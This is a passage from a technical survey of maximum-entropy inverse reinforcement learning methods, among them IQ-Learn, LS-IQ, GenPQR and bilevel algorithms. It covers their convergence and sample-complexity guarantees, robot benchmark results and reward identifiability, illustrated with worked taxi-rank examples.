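The hand calculation that checked the nested loop's answer for the taxi rank worked in this direction. At γ = 0.9, a driver who stays with probability p must have a reward for staying of

θ = log p − 0.1 log(1 − p),

which is −0.0432 at p = 0.811, the probability that matches a stay count of 3.

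That was enough because one weight controlled one free probability. Suppose instead that the same weight applies to waiting at two ranks, and that the driver stays with probability 0.80 at the first and 0.85 at the second. The formula gives −0.062 for the first rank and 0.027 for the second. The shared weight has to be a compromise between these values, and finding the best one in larger problems usually takes a numerical search.

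### Forerunners in economics and classification

Economists have used the reverse direction since 1993. Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2025), in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL*, trace it to V. Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller, who saw that choice probabilities reveal differences in Q directly:

Q(s,a) − Q(s,b) = log π(a|s) − log π(b|s).

Their method first estimates the choice and transition probabilities from the records. It then simulates future choices with those probabilities to value each action, and finally fits the reward. This avoids Rust's inner loop, but the simulation takes a lot of computation when there are many state variables. Some problems don't need the simulation because one action ends or resets the decision process. Leaving the taxi rank is such an action, and so is replacing a bus engine, which resets the mileage to zero.

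Machine-learning researchers had related ideas before 2021. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes SCIRL, a method by Klein and colleagues that trains a classifier to predict the expert's action in each state. The classifier scores an action by a weighted sum of the feature expectations that follow it, so its weights are also the reward weights. *RIZE* (2025) credits Piot and colleagues (2014) with representing rewards through Q-functions.

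### IQ-Learn

Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, applied the idea to Ho and Ermon's regularised problem, in which the reward can be any table. For a policy π, let Vπ(s) be the average of Q(s,a) − log π(a|s) over the policy's actions. The inverse soft Bellman operator turns Q into a reward:

(TπQ)(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ E[Vπ(s′)].

For a fixed π, every reward r corresponds to exactly one Q, because the linear equations that determine Q from r always have exactly one solution. Garg and colleagues could therefore replace r with TπQ throughout. The learner's expected reward plus entropy then reduces to E[Vπ(s₀)], by the same cancellation that produced the dual objective.

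They chose reward regularisers of the form ψ(r) = Σ ρᴱ (r − F(r)), where F is a concave function of a single reward. With signs reversed, the problem is to maximise over Q, and minimise over π, the function

J(π,Q) = Σ ρᴱ(s,a) F(Q(s,a) − γE[Vπ(s′)]) − E[Vπ(s₀)].

For a given Q, Vπ is highest in every state when π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s)). As long as F never decreases, this policy makes both terms of J as small as possible, so the minimisation has a formula. One maximisation over Q remains:

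Σ ρᴱ(s,a) F(Q(s,a) − γE[V(s′)]) − E[V(s₀)], with V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s,a).

If F(r) = r, this is the negative of the dual objective for a reward with a separate entry for every state and action. It needs no inner loop, because V can be computed directly from the unknowns. With continuous actions, the sum in V becomes an integral, so Garg and colleagues train a separate policy network to approximate exp(Q − V).

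### The squared penalty

Garg and colleagues mainly used F(r) = r − r²/(4α), which penalises squared rewards. This function falls once r exceeds 2α, so the step that gives the policy a formula can fail. In the taxi rank, the driver's discounted visits are 3 for staying and 0.7 for leaving. If α = 0.5 and Q is 3 for staying and 0 for leaving, the formula gives a policy that stays 95% of the time, with V = 3.05, an implied reward for staying of 0.26, and J = −2.38. A policy that always leaves has Vπ = 0, which raises the implied reward for staying to 3, where F is −1.5. This lowers J to −4.5, so the formula's policy does not minimise J.

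An appendix to *IQ-Learn* deals with part of this problem. For any given policy, the best reward satisfies F′(r) = ρ_π/ρᴱ, which cannot be negative, so the best Q lies where F is not decreasing. This does not show that the formula holds for every Q an optimiser may try before reaching the best one.

A shorter argument avoids the difficulty by holding the reward fixed instead of Q. Garg and colleagues prove in a separate lemma that every Q is the optimal soft Q-function for exactly one reward, r = Q − γE[V(s′)]. The policy exp(Q − V) is optimal for that reward whatever F is. Changing variables from r to Q in the regularised dual objective therefore gives the same single maximisation, for any regulariser that doesn't depend on the learner's policy. The objective may no longer be concave in Q. With a full table of Q values, any point where the slope in Q is zero is still a global maximum, because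 the slope in r is also zero there and the objective is concave in r.

### Imitation results and implied rewards

With one expert demonstration per task, IQ-Learn came close to the expert on all five simulated robots.

| Task | GAIL | IQ-Learn | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,253 | 3,546 | 3,533 |
| Half-cheetah | 3,080 | 5,077 | 5,098 |
| Walker | 4,014 | 5,134 | 5,275 |
| Ant | 2,299 | 4,363 | 4,700 |
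| Humanoid | 233 | 5,227 | 5,313 |

It also learned arcade games from screen images. With 20 demonstrations it scored 19 on Pong, where the expert scored 21, and 320 on Breakout, where the expert scored 376. GAIL stayed near random play.

The evidence about the learned rewards is weaker. Their correlation with the true rewards was 0.99 on Hopper, 0.86 on half-cheetah and 0.67 on Pong. The Hopper figure compares totals for whole episodes, and GAIL's reward reached 0.90 on the same measure. Hopper episodes end when the robot falls, so almost any positive reward adds up to more in longer episodes, and a high correlation is little evidence that the learned reward gives speed and effort the right relative weights. On a small grid, IQ-Learn recovered rewards very similar to those of the 2008 method and was more than three times as fast. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that the learned rewards depend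 on the environment's dynamics, which makes them harder to use in other environments.

Zeng and colleagues, like Kang and colleagues, raise the stronger objection that the learned Q may not satisfy the soft Bellman equation. This can't be literally true of an exact table of Q-values, which always satisfies the equation for the reward computed from it. But the objection holds if the reward must belong to a particular family or is known in advance for some action, because IQ-Learn enforces neither condition. It also holds when the policy network and the Q network disagree.

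### Corrections to IQ-Learn

Garg and colleagues found training on the continuous tasks more stable when they penalised squared rewards on the learner's actions as well as the expert's. *LS-IQ* (Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues, 2023) points out that this penalty depends on the policy, so exp(Q − V) no longer solves the inner problem. With this penalty, the shorter argument above fails too.

They also explain why the change helps. With a penalty on the expert's actions only, the best reward for a given policy is 2α(1 − ρ_π/ρᴱ), which has no lower limit. With the mixed penalty it is

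r = (1/c) (ρᴱ − ρ_π)/(ρᴱ + ρ_π),

where c sets the strength of the penalty, so it always lies between −1/c and 1/c. Suppose that a driver takes the risky shortcut on 10% of trips and the learner on 50%. With α = 1 and c = 1, the first formula gives the shortcut a reward of −8 and the second gives −0.67. If the driver never takes it, the first reward is minus infinity and the second is −1. Both formulas give zero when the imitation is exact, so these rewards fade in the same way as GAIL's.

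Apart from the entropy term, using the mixed penalty amounts to training Q by least squares with fixed rewards, such as 1 for the expert's actions and −1 for the learner's. These rewards also imply a value for the absorbing state at the end of an episode. IQ-Learn sets this value to zero, which creates the termination bias that Kostrikov and colleagues found in adversarial methods. Al-Hafez and colleagues instead set it to the discounted sum of receiving the state's fixed reward forever, which is 100 or −100 at γ = 0.99. In a toy task where entering a forbidden area ended the episode, the corrected version reached the goal consistently but IQ-Learn did not.

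To make the policy step correct again, Al-Hafez and colleagues trained an extra network that accounts for the penalty on the learner's actions. It made little difference in their ablations. Replacing the learned target for the expert's Q values with the constant 1/(c(1−γ)) helped much more, though they describe this change as justified only intuitively. Their method matched or beat the alternatives on the simulated robots. However, using the constant assigns the same value to everything the expert does, which is harmless for imitation but discards information about how the expert trades off one goal against another.

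### One convex program for weights and values

IQ-Learn drops the restriction that the reward is θ·φ(s,a). Keeping that restriction means solving for the weights and the values together. In 2012 the economists Che-Lin Su and Kenneth Judd did this for Rust's problem by giving an optimiser both sets of unknowns, with the Bellman equations as constraints. The soft Bellman equation is not linear in V, so Kang and colleagues cannot be right to describe the resulting problem as a linear program. As an equality constraint, the equation does not generally define a convex set either.

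Replacing the equality with an inequality makes the problem convex. For linear rewards, the program is to minimise

E[V(s₀)] − θ·μᴱ

over θ and V, subject to

V(s) ≥ log Σₐ exp(θ·φ(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′)) in every state s.

The objective is linear. The right-hand side of the constraint is the logarithm of a sum of exponentials of linear functions. This is jointly convex in θ and V, so the pairs (θ, V) that satisfy the constraint form a convex set.

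The inequality does not change the answer. Suppose V satisfies the inequality for some θ. Applying the soft Bellman equation to V can only lower it, and so can each further application, because a lower V on the right gives a lower V on the left. Repeated application converges to the true soft value function, so V is at least as high as that function in every state. Minimising E[V(s₀)] therefore lowers V to the true value at the starting states, and the program has the same minimum as the dual objective.

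In the taxi rank example, the program minimises V − 3θ subject to V ≥ log(exp(θ + 0.9V) + 1). At θ = −0.0432, V = 2 satisfies the constraint because the right-hand side is 1.916, but V = 1.5 violates it because the right-hand side is 1.546. The lowest V that satisfies it is 1.665, which is the correct soft value.

Setting the derivative with respect to V to zero shows that the multiplier on this constraint is 1/(1 − 0.9p), the expected discounted number of visits to the rank. Setting the derivative with respect to θ to zero makes p times the multiplier equal to 3. The optimiser therefore recovers both the reward and the occupancy measure, which here is 3.7 discounted visits, 3 of which end in staying.

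The program has one value and one constraint per state and needs known transition probabilities, so it suits the same small problems as the nested loop. It generally has no closed-form solution, so the optimiser still iterates. But it improves the weights and values together, without solving for V completely before each change of weights.

### Fixing how often each state occurs

The same program follows from the original problem over occupancy measures if each traffic-balance equation is given a multiplier, V(s). Causal entropy depends on the ratio of ρ(s,a) to the total of ρ over all actions in state s, so doubling every entry of ρ leaves the ratios unchanged and doubles the entropy. All the other terms that contain ρ double too, so the maximum of their sum over ρ is either zero or infinite. The maximisation therefore leaves only the constraint that this maximum be zero.

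Alkır and colleagues obtain an explicit formula instead. They study a large population of agents in a steady state, and they assume that the long-run share of the expert population in each state, d(s), is known. The learned policy must preserve these shares. The entropy then becomes −Σ ρ(s,a) log(ρ(s,a)/d(s)), with a known constant in place of the policy's own total, and maximising over probability distributions works just as it did for the loaded die. With multipliers v(s) for the balance equations and c(s) for the shares, the dual objective is

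log Σ d(s) exp[θ·φ(s,a) + c(s) + Σ v(s′)(P(s′|s,a) − d(s′))] − θ·μᴱ − Σ c(s) d(s),

where the first sum runs over states and actions, and μᴱ is now a long-run average. Evaluating this takes one pass through the table, with no soft Bellman equation to solve. Alkır and colleagues prove that gradient descent with a constant step size is justified.

The formula comes from requiring the policy to preserve the share of time spent in every state. This requirement is much stronger than feature matching, and is like adding a separate feature for each state. The resulting policy is soft-optimal for θ·φ plus an extra reward for each state, so θ alone does not explain the behaviour. The requirement also leaves the policy little freedom. With N states and two actions per state, a policy has N free probabilities, and the balance equations normally fix N − 1 of them. The paper's sufficient condition for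 strong convexity then permits at most one feature.

Assuming known shares is natural in a mean-field game, where the population's distribution affects every agent's rewards and transitions, but it is harder to justify for a few taxi drivers on 300,000 road segments. When Alkır and colleagues allow a more flexible reward, built from a kernel that measures how similar situations are, they drop the explicit formula and return to a soft Bellman equation.

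### Classification and regression from recorded data

If the transition probabilities are unknown and no simulator exists, the analyst must work from recorded triples of state, action and next state. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) shows how to recover a reward from them with standard tools. The method, GenPQR, first trains a classifier to estimate log π(a|s), the log probability of each action. These log probabilities already explain the behaviour if used as the reward, with V = 0 everywhere. Many other rewards also explain it, so the analyst has to add a condition to choose one.

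The simplest condition is a reference action a₀ whose reward is zero in every state. Since r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)], setting r(s,a₀) to zero gives

V(s) = −log π(a₀|s) + γ E[V(s′)|s,a₀].

This equation is linear in V because it no longer contains the logarithm of a sum of exponentials. It is the ordinary equation for the value of a policy that always takes a₀ and receives −log π(a₀|s) at each step. The taxi-rank calculation is a special case in which a₀ is the action of leaving. More generally, the equation stays linear if the analyst fixes the average reward in each state under any chosen distribution over actions.

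GenPQR solves an equivalent equation for Q by repeated regression. Each round predicts, from the state and action, the log probability plus the discounted Q of the next recorded state, with that Q averaged over the chosen distribution. GenPQR goes through this series of rounds only once, and no reward weights change during it.

Kang and colleagues combine the two stages. Writing π_Q for the policy exp(Q − V), they minimise the average over the records of

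−log π_Q(a|s) + 1[a = a₀] (r(s,a₀) + γE[V(s′)] − Q(s,a))²,

where the indicator 1[a = a₀] is 1 for the reference action and 0 otherwise, and r(s,a₀) is known. The first term fits the choices. The second is the squared error in the Bellman equation at the reference action. Both terms can reach their minimum at the same Q, so with unlimited data, minimising the sum gives the correct Q wherever the expert goes.

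This objective is very close to IQ-Learn's. When IQ-Learn uses only recorded data, it minimises the average of −log π_Q(a|s) plus r(s,a)²/(4α). If the reference reward is zero, the second term in Kang and colleagues' objective is the same squared penalty, up to its weight, but applied only to the reference action. IQ-Learn's penalty pulls all rewards towards zero. The table shows the taxi driver's rewards under each condition, with the probability of staying fixed at 0.811.

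| Condition | Reward for staying | Reward for leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving is worth zero | −0.043 | 0 |
| The two rewards average zero | −0.039 | 0.039 |
| Squared rewards are smallest (IQ-Learn with a very weak penalty) | −0.041 | 0.018 |

The squared Bellman error computed from one sampled next state is too large on average, because it includes the variance of the discounted next-state value. If the next state is worth 1 or 3 with equal probability and γ = 0.9, the squared error averages 0.81 even when Q is exactly right. Kang and colleagues remove this variance by training a second function in an inner maximisation, which turns the minimisation into a min–max problem. They prove that gradient steps still converge to the global solution. The proof relies on the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which requires the squared slope to be at least a fixed positive multiple of the objective's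 height above its minimum, so descent can stall only at a minimum. In tests on Rust's bus-engine problem and a version with many more state variables, the method matched or outperformed the alternatives.

Both approaches require the expert to take every action with positive probability, and the records must include the reference action often enough for the analyst to learn what follows it. GenPQR also needs records from the states that the chosen distribution over actions would lead to. Its error bound grows with 1/(1−γ) and with 1/√p, where p is the smallest action probability. The second factor is 10 when p is 1% and 100 when p is 0.01%. The driver who never takes the shortcut violates the positive-probability requirement, since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

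The experiments in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* show that relying on a rare reference action makes the reward estimate less accurate. They compare GenPQR with DeepPQR, an earlier method that learns values only from records of the reference action. With 200 trajectories, in which 16% of steps used that action, the mean squared error of the reward was 0.91 for GenPQR and 2.60 for DeepPQR. With 2,500 trajectories and a more common reference action, the errors were 0.60 and 0.70. When the number of actions rose to 40, DeepPQR's error exceeded 4 while GenPQR's stayed below 0.5.

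A second data set can replace the reference action. In a test with 20 actions, the researchers estimated the average reward in each state from 5,000 additional trajectories that recorded states and outcomes but no actions. This cut GenPQR's error from 0.443 to 0.210. All of these tests used simulated data with deterministic transitions, and the reference action's true reward was zero, whereas nobody can check from a taxi driver's records whether leaving the rank is worth exactly zero.

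## From 2022: updating reward and policy together, with guarantees

Making the value function the unknown removes the inner loop, but it becomes harder to keep the reward in a chosen family. Zeng and colleagues kept the reward weights as the unknowns and shortened the inner loop instead. They posed the problem on two levels:

outer level: choose θ to maximise ℓ(θ) = E[Σₜ γᵗ log π_θ(aₜ|sₜ)],

inner level: π_θ is the policy that maximises E[Σₜ γᵗ (r(sₜ,aₜ;θ) − log π(aₜ|sₜ))].

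The outer level fits the reward to the expert's choices, and the inner level finds the soft-optimal policy for that reward. For linear rewards, ℓ is the negative of the dual objective. The nested loop solves the inner level completely before each update of θ, whereas Zeng and colleagues take only one policy improvement step.

### One policy step for each reward step

Each round starts with weights θ and a policy π, and has six steps:

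1. Compute the soft Q-values of π under the current reward. These assume that the agent keeps following π, so they are not yet the best attainable values.
2. Replace π with a policy proportional to exp(Q(s,a)) in each state.
3. Draw one expert trajectory from the demonstrations.
4. Run the new policy to produce one learner trajectory.
5. Add up γᵗ ∂r/∂θ along each trajectory, and subtract the learner's total from the expert's. With linear rewards, this is the difference in feature counts.
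6. Move θ by a step size α times that difference.

The first two steps are together equivalent to one step of the Newton–Kantorovich method that Rust used in his study of bus engines, so a single step can make a lot of progress but may require a lot of computation.

The taxi rank example shows how the method behaves. As before, γ is 0.9, the step size is 0.1 and the target is 3 discounted stays. The policy starts with even odds, and the calculation uses expected counts instead of single trajectories.

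| Updates so far | θ | Policy's probability of staying | Soft-optimal probability | Slope used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.757 | 0.835 | −0.629 |
| 1 | 0.0629 | 0.854 | 0.869 | 0.682 |
| 2 | −0.0053 | 0.831 | 0.832 | 0.300 |
| 3 | −0.0353 | 0.815 | 0.815 | 0.056 |
| 4 | −0.0409 | 0.812 | 0.812 | 0.018 |

The first update moves θ in the wrong direction because the policy is still far from optimal. By the third update, the policy is close to optimal, and θ then approaches the correct value of −0.0432. Restarting the inner loop from zero and stopping after five rounds gave a permanently wrong answer, but here the error disappears over time because each round continues from the previous policy.

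### Why the policy must move faster

If the reward changes too quickly, the learner's trajectories come from a policy that suits an earlier reward, and the gradient is wrong. Zeng and colleagues show that the error in the Q-values satisfies

new error ≤ γ × old error + 2L × (change in θ),

where L limits how fast the soft-optimal Q-values change with θ. If no update changes θ by more than d, the error settles at or below 2Ld/(1−γ). The policy is on the "faster timescale" because its error shrinks by a constant factor each round, while the analyst makes the reward steps small.

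Noise is another reason for small steps. In the taxi rank, the discounted count of a single trip has a standard deviation of about 2.5, so the difference between two trips has a standard deviation of about 3.5. With a step size of 0.1, a typical update near the optimum would move θ by about 0.35, eight times the size of the weight.

Zeng and colleagues set the step size to α₀/K^σ for a run of K rounds. The average squared gradient is then of order K^(−σ) + K^(−(1−σ)). The first term includes the policy's lag, which grows with the step size, and the second arises because the reward moves slowly when steps are small. The two terms are of the same order at σ = 1/2, so reducing the average squared gradient to ε takes on the order of 1/ε² rounds. Halving the gradient itself means reducing its square by a factor of four, which takes about 16 times as many rounds.

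A small gradient only shows that the weights are near a stationary point. With linear rewards, ℓ is concave, so every stationary point is a global optimum. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) shows that this can fail for a finite set of demonstrations. If transitions are random, the likelihood of the recorded choices is not concave in general, even with linear rewards, while the dual objective stays convex. The difference in feature counts is the dual's gradient, so the algorithm still moves toward a global optimum of the dual rather than of the likelihood.

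### Robot experiments

Zeng and colleagues tested their method on simulated robots with one expert trajectory per task. They compared it with IQ-Learn and with f-IRL, which learns a reward on states by matching how often the expert visits them. The second- and third-to-last columns show results for their method with different kinds of reward.

| Task | IQ-Learn | f-IRL | State-only reward | State-action reward | Expert |
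|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,981 | 3,075 | 3,090 | 3,122 | 3,593 |
| Half-cheetah | 4,176 | 4,376 | 4,473 | 4,087 | 5,098 |
| Walker | 3,961 | 4,464 | 4,380 | 4,505 | 5,344 |
| Ant | 4,363 | 4,572 | 4,675 | 4,984 | 5,926 |
| Humanoid | 5,227 | 5,244 | 5,390 | 5,241 | 5,351 |

One version or the other of the new method scores best on every task, but its lead over f-IRL is under 3% on all but the ant. The comparison with IQ-Learn is weaker than it looks. For the last two tasks, Zeng and colleagues used IQ-Learn's published scores, which they could not reproduce. For the first three, they used their own IQ-Learn results, which are lower than the published scores. Those published scores came from different demonstrations, but all three are higher than the new method's.

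Their main criticism of IQ-Learn is that its rewards do not transfer. As evidence, they learned rewards from the healthy ant and used them to train new policies on the ant with two disabled legs. The policies scored 188 with their state-only reward, 156 with f-IRL's, 130 with AIRL's and −1 with IQ-Learn's, against 320 with the true reward. When the methods trained directly on the disabled ant with the healthy ant's demonstrations, the scores were 222, 189, −5 and −12, in the same order.

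IQ-Learn's reward clearly failed to transfer, but the reason is uncertain. Zeng and colleagues attribute the failure to a learned Q-function that does not strictly satisfy the soft Bellman equation. However, IQ-Learn was also the only method in the comparison whose reward could depend on actions, and Fu and colleagues had already found that AIRL's rewards transfer badly when they can also depend on actions rather than only on states.

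The theorem assumes exact Q-values, so it does not cover these experiments. For the robots, Zeng and colleagues used a few steps of soft actor-critic, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that trains one network for the policy and others for its soft Q-values. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization* that this version has no convergence guarantee.

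### Replacing exact values with simulation

Renard, Schlaginhaufen and colleagues removed the need for exact Q-values and infinitely long trajectories in *Convergence of a model-free entropy-regularized inverse reinforcement learning algorithm* (2024). They assume a simulator that can start from any state and action. Each simulated trajectory continues with probability γ after every step, so it reaches step t with probability γᵗ. The undiscounted sum of rewards along this finite trajectory is therefore an unbiased estimate of the infinite discounted sum.

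This assumption is much stronger than being able to run a robot. A driving simulator can place a car on any road at any speed, but nobody can put a real robot arm in every position at every velocity. The method also re-estimates the Q-value of every state-action pair in each round. For Pittsburgh's 900,000 actions at γ = 0.99, even one trajectory per pair means about 90 million simulated turns a round. Renard and colleagues' formula for the total number of samples omits this factor, but the omission doesn't affect the dependence on ε.

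They prove two results for linear rewards whose absolute weights sum to at most 1:

- Order 1/ε² samples are enough to find a reward under which the expert's reward plus entropy is within ε of the maximum.
- Order 1/ε⁴ samples are enough for the soft-optimal policy under that reward to be ε-close to the expert's. This means that in every state, the probabilities of any set of actions differ by at most ε.

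Both results come from the same algorithm and differ only in how they measure success. The expert's shortfall is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies. By Pinsker's inequality, this divergence is at least twice the square of the difference in probabilities. If an expert splits trips 50–50 between two roads and the learned policy splits them 55–45, the probabilities differ by 0.05, but the expert's shortfall is only 0.005. Guaranteeing a difference of at most ε therefore requires a shortfall of order ε², which takes 1/ε⁴ samples.

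Both results require the learner's policies to keep visiting the states that matter, and the second also requires the expert to visit every state. Starting some trips in each state ensures these visits. If no permitted reward explains the expert's behavior exactly, some error remains no matter how many samples the learner uses.

These samples come from the simulator, not from demonstrations. Renard and colleagues' bound has no term for the number of demonstrations because one step of the proof wrongly assumes that the learned weights don't depend on them. A taxi driver who averages 3 discounted stays still leaves the rank immediately on 19% of trips. If the only recorded trip is one of these, the weight on staying falls to its limit of −1, and more simulation won't correct it.

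### How many demonstrations are enough

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour address this question for linear rewards and a finite horizon. They prove that the excess loss falls as 1/n for n expert trajectories, whereas earlier bounds fell as 1/√n. The squared error in the weights, measured relative to the curvature of the dual objective, also falls as 1/n. The dual is roughly quadratic near its minimum, so a small error in the feature averages shifts the weights in proportion to the error but raises the loss only in proportion to its square.

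By the same reasoning, a set of demonstrations can be large enough for imitation and still leave the reward quite uncertain. In the taxi-rank example, 100 recorded trips give an expected loss about 0.004 above the minimum, so the model predicts very well. But the weight's standard error is 0.032, which is large compared with its true value of −0.043. Reducing the error to a tenth of the weight's size takes about 5,400 trips.

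With deterministic transitions, no method can improve on the 1/n rate. With random transitions, minimising the dual can make poor use of the data because the randomness adds noise to its estimate. For the driver who takes the risky shortcut on 10% of trips, minimising the dual requires about 2.1 times as many trips as maximising the likelihood to reach the same accuracy. The likelihood is easy to maximise in this example, but it is not concave in general, so Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour leave open whether any practical algorithm can always match the accuracy of maximum likelihood.

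Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the two-level problem by first fitting the policy with penalised maximum likelihood, then using least squares to select one reward from all those that explain it. Their error bounds cover a single long record in which each choice depends on earlier ones, whereas Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour assume independent trajectories.

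### Without a discount factor

Most of these methods assume that the analyst knows the expert's discount factor. Wu, Ke and Wu (2023), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with the Average Reward Criterion*, drop it and use the long-run average reward per step. Their policy update, called mirror descent, also penalises changes from the current policy. With entropy as the regulariser, the new policy is proportional to

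π(a|s)^(1/(1+η)) × exp(ηQ(s,a)/(1+η)),

where a larger η permits a larger change.

Without discounting, a Bellman update may not shrink the largest error, because a constant added to every value remains after the update. Wu and colleagues therefore measure the error by its span, the largest value minus the smallest, and assume that the update shrinks it. They also assume that under any policy, the agent settles into fixed long-run frequencies of visiting each state. Their method then takes order 1/ε² rounds to approach a stationary point, but errors in the estimated Q-values leave a remainder that more rounds do not reduce.

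On simulated robots, the method beat IQ-Learn and f-IRL on four of five tasks. It scored 7,379 on the humanoid, compared with 3,580 for f-IRL and 7,137 for the expert. f-IRL did better on the ant, scoring 5,460 to the method's 4,053. Wu and colleagues also compared learned rewards with the true ones on two control tasks, a pendulum and a lunar lander, and their method's errors were smaller than IQ-Learn's. This is more direct evidence against IQ-Learn's rewards than the ant experiment, but it covers only two tasks.

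### Which assumptions fail for neural networks

Zeng and colleagues' theorem permits non-linear rewards, but it requires ∂r/∂θ to stay below a fixed bound and to change smoothly for all weights. Even a two-weight network with reward θ₁θ₂ violates the bound, because its derivatives, θ₂ and θ₁, can be arbitrarily large. Limiting the size of the weights keeps the derivatives bounded but does not remove bad stationary points such as (0, 0).

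Zhang and colleagues prove convergence to a global optimum for extremely wide two-layer networks in which only the first layer is trained. At that width, the weights hardly move from their random starting values, so the network's output is almost linear in them, and the objective becomes concave as the width goes to infinity. In effect, the guarantee is for a reward that is linear in a huge number of random features.

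Their single-loop method makes one noisy update of the Q-network per round and needs order 1/ε⁸ rounds, so halving ε multiplies the work by 256. Their nested version makes one more Q-update in each round than in the last, but it needs only order 1/ε⁴ rounds. Its total number of Q-updates is therefore also of order 1/ε⁸, although they present the single-loop method as more efficient. Their bound on the number of demonstrations is also odd, since it falls to zero as the network gets wider. In the experiments, the reward network had just two hidden layers of 64 units. The robots' actions were continuous, while the theory assumes a finite set.

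Two papers from 2026 study a wider class of two-level problems, with learning from people's comparisons of two trajectories as the main example. These problems are harder because the policy determines which trajectories people compare, so the outer gradient must include a term for how the policy changes with the reward. The gradient of the dual objective has no such term because the policy already maximises reward plus entropy.

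Saxena, Gaur and Aggarwal (2026), in *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity*, compute the response from the formula for the soft-optimal policy. The slope of log π is the difference between the slopes of Q and V, divided by the entropy weight, and a learner can estimate both slopes in the same way as ordinary values. This avoids second derivatives and reduces the number of samples from order 1/ε³ to 1/ε², where ε again refers to the squared gradient. If the policy network cannot represent the soft-optimal policy, an error remains in the gradient.

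Earlier analyses of large problems often assumed the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which rules out suboptimal stationary points. Gaur, Saxena and Aggarwal (2026), in *Improved Sample Complexity Analysis For First Order Bilevel Reinforcement Learning*, give a counterexample that has such a point even though the policy is smooth, every action has positive probability and the model can represent the values exactly. They replace the assumption with conditions they can check near the starting point, and also reach a sample complexity of order 1/ε². To do so, they vary the policy network through a fixed number of coordinates, keep it close to a reference policy with a strong penalty, and use fixed features to estimate values. Their guarantee applies to the best policy in that neighbourhood, which may not be the best overall.

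## What reward is recovered, and when it carries over to new settings

Minimising the dual objective determines the policy and its feature expectations, but not necessarily the reward, since many rewards can lead to the same policy.

### Every reward that explains a policy

Suppose that an analyst knows the expert's policy exactly and that every action has a positive probability. The formula behind GenPQR then gives the reward as

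r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ E[V(s′)].

The policy does not reveal V. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that any function V will do. To see why, pick any function v of the state and use it in place of V to define r. The right-hand side of the soft Bellman equation is then

log Σₐ exp(r(s,a) + γE[v(s′)]) = log Σₐ π(a|s) exp(v(s)) = v(s),

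so v solves the equation. With γ below 1 there is only one solution, so v is the soft value function for this reward and π is the soft-optimal policy.

Counting also shows that a policy does not determine the reward. A reward table has one number for every state and action, but a policy has one fewer free number per state because the action probabilities in each state must sum to one. For Pittsburgh's 900,000 actions, more than 300,000 numbers, one per state, would remain undetermined even if the analyst knew the drivers' probabilities perfectly.

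Any two rewards in this set differ by Φ(s) − γE[Φ(s′)], where Φ is the difference between their value functions. This is potential shaping (with the sign of Φ reversed), which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell studied in 1999 for ordinary reinforcement learning. The shaping terms cancel along a trajectory except at the start, as in AIRL. Adding a constant to every reward is the special case in which Φ is constant.

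### Two taxi ranks

A taxi driver works from two ranks, one at the harbour and one at the station. From either rank, a left turn leads to the harbour and a right turn leads to the station. The reward is 1 for each step at the harbour and 0 for each step at the station, and γ is 0.9. Both ranks offer the same choices, so V is 1 higher at the harbour. The log-odds of turning left are therefore 0.9, and the driver turns left 71% of the time.

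Setting V to zero gives a second reward that explains this policy. This reward is log 0.711, or −0.34, for a left turn and log 0.289, or −1.24, for a right turn, wherever the driver is.

Now the town reverses its one-way system, so that left leads to the station and right leads to the harbour. The driver turns right 71% of the time under the first reward, but left 71% of the time under the second, because left turns still earn more reward. The driver therefore usually ends up at the station under the second reward, which lowers the discounted total, measured by the first reward, by 3.8.

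The second reward fails because its value for a left turn includes the value of reaching the harbour. As Fu and colleagues explain, adding a shaping term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) leaves the optimal policy unchanged in any environment if s′ is the next state that actually occurs. But a table r(s,a) that includes the term still uses the next states from the original environment, even when the same actions lead elsewhere in the new one.

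If the reward can be any table of values over states and actions, log π is always a reward that fits the policy π. Inverse reinforcement learning then offers more than copying the policy only if a further assumption selects a better reward from those that fit.

Cao and colleagues also suggest that many maximum-entropy methods implicitly assume a short-sighted expert, who chooses actions with probability proportional to exp(r), where r is the immediate reward. This does not apply to the 2008 path model, whose backward pass also accounts for everything that can follow an action.

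### Combinations of features that no policy can change

With linear features, two weight vectors θ and θ′ lead to the same policy exactly when (θ − θ′)·φ(s,a) equals Φ(s) − γE[Φ(s′)] for some function Φ of the state. The weights are therefore unique only if no nontrivial combination of features has this form, known as potential shaping. Such a combination has the same expected discounted total under every policy, so moving the weights in that direction doesn't change the dual objective.

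For example, suppose the features of an undiscounted trip include the metres climbed and the metres descended. On every route between two places, the climb minus the descent equals the difference in altitude, so route choices determine only the sum of the two weights. A driver who loses 0.02 of reward per metre climbed and nothing per metre descended behaves exactly like one who loses 0.01 per metre of each. A squared penalty on the weights would favour the second description, even if the first is true.

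Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour test whether the policy determines the reward exactly by comparing the ranks of two matrices. The columns of one are the features, and the columns of the other are the possible shaping terms, one for each state. The reward is unique if the rank of the two matrices side by side equals the sum of their separate ranks. The weights are then unique too, provided that no feature is a linear combination of the others. The test assumes known transition probabilities and an expert who is soft-optimal for some permitted reward.

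### Rewards that depend only on the state

Fu and colleagues narrow the set of possible rewards by assuming that both the true reward and the learned one depend only on the state. The difference between them, γE[Φ(s′)|s,a] − Φ(s), then cannot vary with the action. At the taxi ranks, Φ must therefore be the same at the harbour and the station, so the analyst recovers the first reward up to a constant.

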